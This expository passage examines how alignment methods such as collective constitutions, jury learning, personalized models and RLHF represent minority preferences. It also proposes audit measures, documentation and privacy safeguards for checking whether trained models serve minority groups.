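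### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. It produced the disability principle that Anthropic seems to have adopted later. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools did not allow them to match it by race. They also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

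Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and incomprehensible statements, which left 275. Polis divided participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Starting with the statements that had the highest group-aware consensus, the researchers selected statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a consensus score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

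About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and was more likely to describe good behavior than to prohibit bad behavior. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
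| Grade-school math, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human comparisons | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The researchers describe the harmlessness gap as barely significant. A lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability.

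Public principles can therefore change a model's behavior with little loss of ability. How minorities fared is less clear, because the researchers chose not to analyze votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### What consensus leaves out

Critics of consensus methods object that they favor bland statements. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, but this agreement settles few cases where groups want different things. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

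One of their results fits this objection. They compared both models' answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers of Americans across the political spectrum. The model with the public constitution matched every political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

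Consensus can also exclude a principle that matters only to a minority, even when almost nobody opposes it. Suppose deaf participants formed one of two groups, and all of them wanted the AI to describe important sounds when it summarizes a video. If 60% of hearing participants agreed, 35% passed and 5% disagreed, the score would be about 0.60, below the cutoff of 0.723. Excluding passes from the calculation would raise the score to 0.92, but would also favor statements that most voters found unclear. The principle on disability scored above the cutoff, so the method can protect a minority's interest when other people already recognize it.

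*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That description is too simple for the two groups that Polis identified, because no statement could reach 0.723 unless roughly that share of each group supported it. The criticism is fair for smaller communities. Suppose a community made up 5% of each opinion group, and all its members opposed a statement that 90% of each group's other members supported. Each group's support would be 85.5%, and the product would be 0.731, enough for the statement to enter the constitution.

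*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the process has no formal guarantees. Adding a proportional rule would not be enough, because a person who approves of 60 bland principles would already count as well represented. Participants would also need a way to show which principles matter most to them. Huang and colleagues gave all the selected statements equal weight and list this as a limitation.

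### How OpenAI handled disagreement

When OpenAI sought public input in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, participants judged examples instead of writing principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

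A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The average of 80% could hide a cohesive minority. OpenAI would find the same average whether everyone agreed with the rankings 80% of the time, or four fifths of participants agreed 90% of the time and the remaining fifth only 40%. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers can look for such a group.

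OpenAI's researchers and an AI system drafted changes to the Model Spec based on where it differed from participants' views. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that later work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values.

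A view held only by a cohesive minority was therefore unlikely to change the document. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), however, finds that major developers have explored democratic alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of the constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. In the funeral case, a rule to be considerate might be settled, while the choice of customs would be contested, so the model could ask which customs the family follows. The proposal's evidence comes from a simulation in which the process held up when 50% of citizens were bad actors, as long as 75% of the deliberating body had good intentions. A simulation can't show whether a real majority would admit that a provision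 it likes is contested.

### Juries of simulated raters

A developer can also keep raters' views separate during training and decide later whose views should count in each case. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this for a model that detects toxic online comments. The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters.

The method works as follows:

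1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score any comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past ratings and the rater's demographic groups.
2. Let the developer choose the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, with a set number of seats for each ethnic group.
3. Fill the seats by drawing matching raters at random, predict their scores and take the average.
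4. Repeat the draw 100 times and use the median of the juries' averages.

Suppose majority raters would score a comment at 0.6 and minority raters at 2, and the developer counts a score of 1 or more as toxic. A 12-member jury with two minority members gives an average of 0.83, so the comment stays up. With four minority members, the average is 1.07 and the comment counts as toxic. The software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows the developer when a decision depends on who is on the jury. The developer can also vary the jury by topic, such as by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women.

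The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When Gordon and colleagues used raters' demographic groups but not their individual identities, the average error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from individual differences that group labels don't capture.

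The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the designs. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on about 14% of comments. The comparison changed both the prediction method and the mix of raters, so the 14% figure doesn't measure the effect of diversity alone. Including a jury with the same makeup as the original data would have separated the two effects.

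Jury learning still produces one verdict for everybody, so assigning jury seats to groups is a way of weighting them. Its advantage is that the weights are visible and easy to change. But the developer chooses them and could leave a group out, as Gordon and colleagues warn. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup and letting outsiders try different juries.

The jurors are also simulations. Each is based on a real person's ratings, which makes it better grounded than an AI model told to answer as a deaf person would, but most of these raters had judged only about 20 comments. The raters never see the cases their simulations decide, and can't discuss them or change their minds.

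### Giving different users different answers

If the groups don't need a single verdict, they can have separate models. In the three-response example, a model for the majority would give A and a model for the minority would give C. Everyone would receive a value of 1, which no shared model can achieve.

Developers have several ways to do this without training a complete model for each person. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, surveys the main ones:

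- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behavior of a shared model, and each user or group can have its own.
- A user embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes a person's past behavior, so that the model can treat people with similar preferences alike.
- A mixture of experts contains several specialized modules and learns which to use for a given user and request.
- A personalized reward model adds an individual adjustment to a score that applies to everyone.
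- A steerable model follows preferences that a user states directly or that the system adds to the prompt.

The last of these may suit very small minorities best, because a user can state a need that the training data hardly covers. Embeddings and adapters require evidence of each person's preferences, which a new user has not yet supplied.

Suppose the system sorts users into groups as in the earlier example with raters, where 20% belong to the minority and people make their own group's typical choice 80% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that a particular user belongs to the minority, A has an expected value of $1-p$, B has 0.6 and C has $p$.

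| What the system has seen | Chance the user belongs to the minority | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | A |
| One choice typical of the minority | 50% | B |
| Two choices typical of the minority | 80% | C |

New minority users therefore get the majority's answer first, and a better one may come too late for someone planning a funeral. The system would avoid this problem by asking about the family's customs. Gârbacea also recommends that a system ask for clarification when it is unsure what a user prefers.

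Asking doesn't help people who don't know what they are missing. In the college chatbot example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't request information about it. The chatbot could guess from other clues that the student has a low income, but the student may want to keep that private. Gârbacea counts such inferences, which can also reveal health or sexual orientation, among the serious risks of personalization.

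### The case for personalized preferences

Gârbacea argues, partly on the basis of Arrow's impossibility theorem, that developers should stop training models toward an average of people's preferences. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea accepts that it doesn't apply directly to RLHF, but draws the broader lesson that every way of combining different preferences involves a choice of values.

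The practical argument for separate models is stronger. A model trained on average preferences may suit nobody, and a user with several unusual tastes will lose out on each one. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, separate settings can satisfy the 40% without taking anything from the 60%. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, though these figures don't show how much of the benefit went to minority users. Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle, since one system can serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

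Critics reply that personalized models could trap people in their existing opinions and learn to manipulate them. Gârbacea takes both risks seriously but argues that shared models can narrow opinion too. The paper cites research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people used language models extensively. That research examined language model use in general, so it doesn't establish that averaging raters' preferences caused the rise.

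Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which would let users freely choose a model's tone, format and level of detail. Personalization on value-laden or sensitive subjects would need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety and the treatment of third parties would be the same for everyone.

### Where personalization doesn't settle the conflict

An AI model's output often affects people other than its user. Suppose 10 officials use a model to help decide 10,000 disability claims. Giving each official a personalized version could satisfy all 10, including one who prefers to demand unnecessary paperwork, and still serve the claimants badly. Bounded personalization would put decisions like these under common rules, but someone would have to decide the rules. Gârbacea suggests setting them through transparent deliberation, with procedures for challenging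 the result. Setting common rules brings back the problem of combining different people's views, in the cases where mistakes can do the most harm.

Even style preferences can affect people other than the user. A landlord may prefer a curt tone, which harms nobody when the AI is only answering the landlord's questions, but if the AI drafts an eviction letter in that tone, the tenant has to read it. A developer therefore can't sort preferences into private and public ones by subject alone, because their effect on others also depends on how the user uses the text.

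In other cases, people have to share one output. A family with members from both funeral traditions needs a single order of service, and B may be the only version they can all accept. A forum has to decide whether a comment stays up, and a public agency may need one official notice for everyone. Even a fully personalized chatbot needs a default for new users. If the default were A and only a quarter of minority users changed it, the other three quarters would still get an answer they value at zero. Offering several defaults, as OpenAI suggests, would help only if the company had a fair way to decide who starts with which one.

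A user's wishes can also conflict with the interests of an affected community. Someone might consistently prefer jokes that rely on stereotypes about deaf people, and a model trained on that person's choices would learn to write them. Gârbacea would not allow personalization to produce content that harms third parties, but people disagree about what counts as harm. In the focus groups mentioned earlier, disabled participants often found harmful stereotypes in answers that were not openly hostile. If a developer treated such jokes only as a sensitive subject, the proposed safeguard, user control, would protect the person who asked for the joke but would not protect deaf people.

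The developer therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the user's preferences. To set it, the developer could ask deaf people to judge sample jokes, or give them most of the seats on a simulated jury that screens the model's answers. It could then personalize the humor within that limit. The limit would have to apply even when users overwhelmingly prefer a joke that exceeds it, since they would otherwise outvote deaf people again.

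## Checking whether the trained model represents the minority

A developer can recruit minority raters, keep the careful ones and combine everyone's judgments fairly, and still end up with a model that rarely gives the answers the minority prefers. That can happen because a model's writing depends on its pretraining text, example answers and drift penalty as well as on raters' comparisons. The developer therefore has to test the finished model with held-out raters, people whose judgments weren't used to train it.

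### How training can undo a fair aggregate

The drift penalty ties a model to its starting point, which may already be biased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for two responses, which holds when the penalty is 1. Let $p_0$ be the starting model's probability of giving the first response, and $q$ the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater prefers it to the second. The trained model then gives the first response with probability

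$$p_1 = \frac{p_0\, q}{p_0\, q + (1-p_0)(1-q)}$$

Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that 40% of raters prefer the minority's response, but the starting model gives that response only 1% of the time. After training, the model gives it 0.7% of the time. Even if the reward model predicted 80%, the trained model would give it only about 4% of the time. If the starting model never gives the response, no reward can make the trained model give it. The paper's term for this extreme case is preference collapse.

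Example answers can affect a model's stances more than comparisons between answers do. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics during training and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations made it 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and it reached roughly that level within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on synthetic instructions instead made it 15 points more likely to be supportive.

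Later training on two widely used preference datasets usually changed these stances much less, though one method increased support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly expressed similar values. They then built pairs of responses with opposite values. Direct preference optimization on these pairs increased support for immigration by 53 points, while PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, left it unchanged. A minority's comparisons may therefore have little effect if the responses don't differ on what the minority cares about, or if the algorithm keeps the model close to its starting point.

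A reward model's rankings also depend on the pretrained model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Llama or Gemma, and scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. It took about 100,000 comparisons to narrow this gap substantially, and that number was not enough for reward models based on Qwen. These are rankings of words, not of any group's views, but they suggest that a few thousand comparisons from a minority may not outweigh what a reward model has already learned.

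Biases in a reward model don't always reach the finished model. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested the Starling reward model on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions in Gallup polls, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. But the language model trained with it ranked countries much as it had before that training, perhaps because such questions seldom came up in training. A developer that tested only the reward model would have expected a bias that the finished model didn't pick up.

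### Three measures

Reward-model accuracy for a group is the share of the group's held-out comparisons in which the model scores the rater's chosen response higher. In the earlier 70/30 example, a pooled reward model always scores A higher, so it is 90% accurate for the majority and 10% accurate for the minority. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 66% would hide this gap. If a group's members split 70/30 on every comparison, no reward model can be more than 70% accurate for that group.

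The win rate for the worst-served group is a measure of the finished model. Held-out raters compare its answers with those of another model, and the developer reports the lowest result:

$$W_{\min} = \min_g \frac{\text{comparisons in which group } g \text{ prefers the new model}}{\text{all comparisons by group } g}$$

A rate of 50% means the group likes the two models equally. As in max-min training, the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so every group needs enough raters to keep the noise small.

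Even a large project can collect too few votes from a minority group to compare pairs of models precisely. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, for which researchers recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic strata in Britain and the US to compare 28 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports vote counts for 15 of the models in a later version of HUMAINE. The largest of four ethnic groups cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. If these votes were spread evenly over the 105 possible pairs of models, each pair would have about 136 votes from the largest group and 13 from the smallest, with margins of error of about 8 and 27 percentage points. The smallest group's votes would still be enough to estimate how well one model does against all 14 rivals combined, with a margin of about 7 points.

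The remaining measure is the share of disputed cases in which the model's choice matches the minority's preference. A case is disputed if most majority raters prefer one response and most minority raters prefer the other. This is the most direct test of whether the majority's preference always prevails.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has held-out raters from both groups compare pairs of responses, and finds 300 disputed pairs. The auditor gives each prompt to the finished model, at its normal settings, and collects one answer. Other held-out raters, who don't know where the answers came from, decide which of the two original responses each answer is closer to. The minority makes up 20% of the population, and the model sides with it 36 times:

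$$\hat p = \frac{36}{300} = 12\%, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{300}} \approx 8\% \text{ to } 16\%$$

If the developer promised the minority its proportional share, the model should have sided with the minority about 60 times. The chance of 36 or fewer would then be well under 1 in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

The result doesn't show that 20% was the right target. A developer that wanted the majority's answer every time would expect 0%. If the disputes were about medication doses, 12% could be dangerously high. Trivial and serious disputes also count equally toward the figure, so the auditor should report the serious ones separately.

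Several details of the method could change the result:

- The 300 cases may not be independent. If they came from 30 topics with ten cases each, and results within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth only about 107 independent cases. The interval would widen to about 6% to 18%.
- Some disputes may be false, because a few minority raters gave unusual answers. If 60 of the 300 were false and the model gave the majority's answer in all of them, its true rate would be 36 out of 240, or 15%.
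- Compromises need their own category. A model that offered a compromise in 200 cases and sided with the minority in 12 of the other 100 would also score 12% on those 100, but would probably serve the minority much better.
- The auditor has to sample answers as users would receive them. A model that gave the minority's response 20% of the time on every prompt would score 0% if the auditor looked only at its most probable answer.

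### Tracing a shortfall to its source

The developer can measure the minority's share at each stage to see where it fell. The table gives invented results for two developers whose models both score 12%.

| Measurement | Developer with a filtering problem | Developer with a training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of recruited raters | 20% | 20% |
| Minority's share after quality checks | 12% | 20% |
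| Minority's weight in the combined judgments | 12% | 20% |
| Reward model's predicted support for the minority's response | 12% | 20% |
| Trained model's answers that match the minority's preference | 12% | 12% |

A figure below 20% in the first row would point to recruitment, and a fall between the second and third rows to aggregation.

At least two explanations could still account for the second developer's 12%. With predicted support of 20%, the model would give the minority's response 12% of the time if it had given it 35% of the time before preference training and the drift penalty was 1. The result would be the same if the model had started at 50% and the penalty was 0.7. The developer can tell which explanation fits by running the same audit on the model before preference training. Different example answers would address the first problem, and a stronger penalty would address the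 second. To confirm the cause, the developer would have to change only the suspected stage, retrain the model and repeat the audit.

### Whose opinions reward models favor

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with US survey responses from 60 demographic groups. The method was to score every possible answer to each of 493 questions and convert the scores into percentages. A group's alignment with the model is then

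$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D_q}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_q$ is the distance between the model's percentages and the group's on question $q$, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance.

The reward models ranked groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and weak for ethnic groups (0.30). The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't reliably improve alignment with it. On a separate stereotype test, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups.

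Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the results describe older models. The method may favor reward models whose scores are close together. If two answers differ by 0.1 points, the conversion gives a split of about 52% to 48%, which will look like a good match for any divided group. The group rankings are therefore more informative than the absolute alignment scores.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models treat the same content differently depending on dialect. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and used software to translate them into African American Language, a variety of English. All 17 reward models became less accurate at picking the better response, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

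All 17 models also gave the translated responses lower scores than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, 11 of the models scored the African American Language version higher on average. Part of the difference may be because the software's translations sounded unnatural. The accuracy test used the original dataset's choices as the right answers, so it doesn't measure how well the reward models predict what speakers of the dialect prefer.

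*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten newer reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a question written in standard English and in African American English. On average, scores were higher with the standard English version for algorithm problems and with the African American English version for logic and planning problems. The differences were small, but an audit of only one kind of task could have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

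### How rating scales and disagreement affect the result

The evidence so far comes from models that others had already trained, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the training itself in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who judged responses to prompts about gender on five qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of the data and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

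| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point ratings, all kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point ratings, all kept | −0.225 |
| Yes or no ratings, all kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point ratings, averaged for each response | −0.229 |
| Five-point ratings, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point ratings, one rater per response | −0.146 |
| Five-point ratings, unanimous cases only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the effect may come from having more data, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed on 85% of responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones left very little data. But averaging, like a majority vote, leaves one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the information lost in a majority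 vote matters too.

The researchers also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored slightly lower on toxicity (by 0.035) than models trained on men's. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' feedback. But Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to the White participants' standard, so the lower score doesn't mean that Black raters' feedback made the models worse. None of the raters judged the finished models, so we can't tell from this study whether keeping disagreement made any minority more satisfied.

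### Gaps between countries and dialects

Training can help every group and still widen the gaps between groups. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and asked them to name the secret word. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model was right about 8% of the time in each dialect. Fine-tuning on one set of example answers raised its accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models they tested, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Most of the change came from fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training added little.

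They also compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before fine-tuning and preference training, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' answers 2.5 points more than with Americans'. Afterward, they agreed with Americans' answers 3.5 points more than with Nigerians'. Agreement with Americans also grew relative to agreement with people in Jordan and China, but not relative to agreement with people in Germany or Australia.

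These were small models from 2023, but dialect gaps persist in newer ones. Elle tested models including GPT-5.5 on reasoning problems and found lower accuracy on African American English in every model family. Nine smaller models lost 3.1 points on average. Typing errors and translation into other languages lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Elle didn't train any models, so it can't identify the stage at which the gap arose.

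### What outsiders need to see

An outsider can run the audit on any publicly available model, but needs the developer's records to find out why a model underrepresents the minority. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for anyone who publishes a dataset of human ratings, covering the task, the choice of raters, the platform, the analysis and the dataset's later maintenance. These questions cover most of what an auditor needs, though preference training calls for more detail.

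| Record | Closest item in CrowdWorkSheets | Detail to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rater numbers by group | Overall statistics on raters' demographics | Raters and comparisons per group at each stage |
| Instructions | The exact instructions for raters | Later changes to them |
| Removals | How the developer defined and assessed quality | How many people each check removed from each group |
| Weights | How individual answers relate to the final labels | Each group's weight and the reason for it |
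| Payer | Raters' pay and the choice of platform | Who paid, and whether pay or future work depended on agreement |

The removal figures would be especially useful. In the earlier example of a 50-question test with contested items, 200 minority raters took the test and about 22 remained in the pool. A developer that reported only its final pool and a high agreement score would conceal this loss.

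CrowdWorkSheets also includes questions about whether communities the model could affect are represented among the raters, and whether raters can withdraw their data later. But deleting someone's comparisons from a dataset doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the list with an invented project on toxic tweets. Its developers use a gold-question test with their own answers, removing anyone who fails to label several "unambiguously toxic" tweets as toxic. Because they disclose the test, readers can ask to see the tweets and dispute the labels.

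Developers publish much less than this. The recent system cards and training summaries described earlier don't even include the number of raters in each group, which is the first record in the table. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues observed that most human preference datasets since InstructGPT had also left out raters' demographics.

Companies may keep better records internally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that documentation had become more common, but that attempts to involve raters and users often ran into difficulties. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review offers little evidence about Chinese developers. Internal records also don't help outsiders unless someone independent can inspect them.

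### Reporting on small groups

The detail that makes an audit useful can expose individual raters. Suppose a developer publishes results for 40 raters, broken down by religion, disability and country, and only one of them is a deaf Muslim in Malaysia. Anyone who knows she worked on the project could learn her answers about religion. Results for a group of three also reveal what each member said if all three gave the same answer.

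A developer can withhold results for groups with fewer than, say, ten members, but it also has to prevent readers from recovering those results by subtraction. If it reports 40 raters in total and 37 in the other groups, readers can tell that the hidden group has three members, and they may be able to work out its answers from the totals in the same way.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, gives a more formal guarantee. For a single count to which each person contributes one answer, a common version adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise typically shifts a group's percentage by about 7 points if the group has 20 members and 0.3 points if it has 500. The noise therefore distorts results most for small groups, which are already the hardest to measure.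 Publishing many results about the same people requires more noise to maintain the same guarantee.

Withholding everything also makes it hard to tell how minorities fared, as in Collective Constitutional AI, which lacked results by demographic group. For very small groups, it may be better for an outside body, such as one that already runs a rating panel, to hold the individual records, check the developer's claims, and publish only its conclusions and the larger groups' figures.

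### Should an affected community judge the result itself?

Measuring how well a model serves a group requires a standard of good service, and outsiders may choose the wrong one. Mire and colleagues found that reward models favored replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Some speakers might want a reply in their own dialect, while others might find it mocking. More accurate tests of the reward models wouldn't settle which reply is better, and Mire and colleagues call for work with the dialect's speakers. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that better performance in a community's language is not always good for that community, because others can use it for surveillance or targeted harassment.

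The case for letting the affected community judge the model is strongest when no one in that community was a rater. In the disability-claims example, an auditor could find that the model agrees with held-out officials 95% of the time even though claimants can't follow its letters. Only the claimants can report whether they understood what evidence to send.

Claimants' judgment is also limited, because each sees only their own letters and can't tell whether the model rejects people with one condition more often than people with another. Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which an organization extracts data from a marginalized group without enough regard for how it will use the data. For example, a developer might ask claimants to describe their conditions for an audit, then use the answers to train a fraud detector.

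The community and the auditor could divide the work. Claimants would choose some of the test cases, decide what counts as an acceptable letter and judge the model's letters without knowing which system wrote them. The auditor would recruit a wide enough sample, count the results and check for patterns that no single claimant could see. Legal questions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, would go to people who know the law.

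This would make the claimants' judgment strong evidence, in Coyne's sense, but it would give them no authority over the decision to use the model. If the developer or the public agency wanted to give them some, it could commit to a condition, such as not using the model until at least 80% of claimants in a representative sample find its letters clear. It would need to commit before the audit, because a condition set after seeing the results would not protect the claimants.
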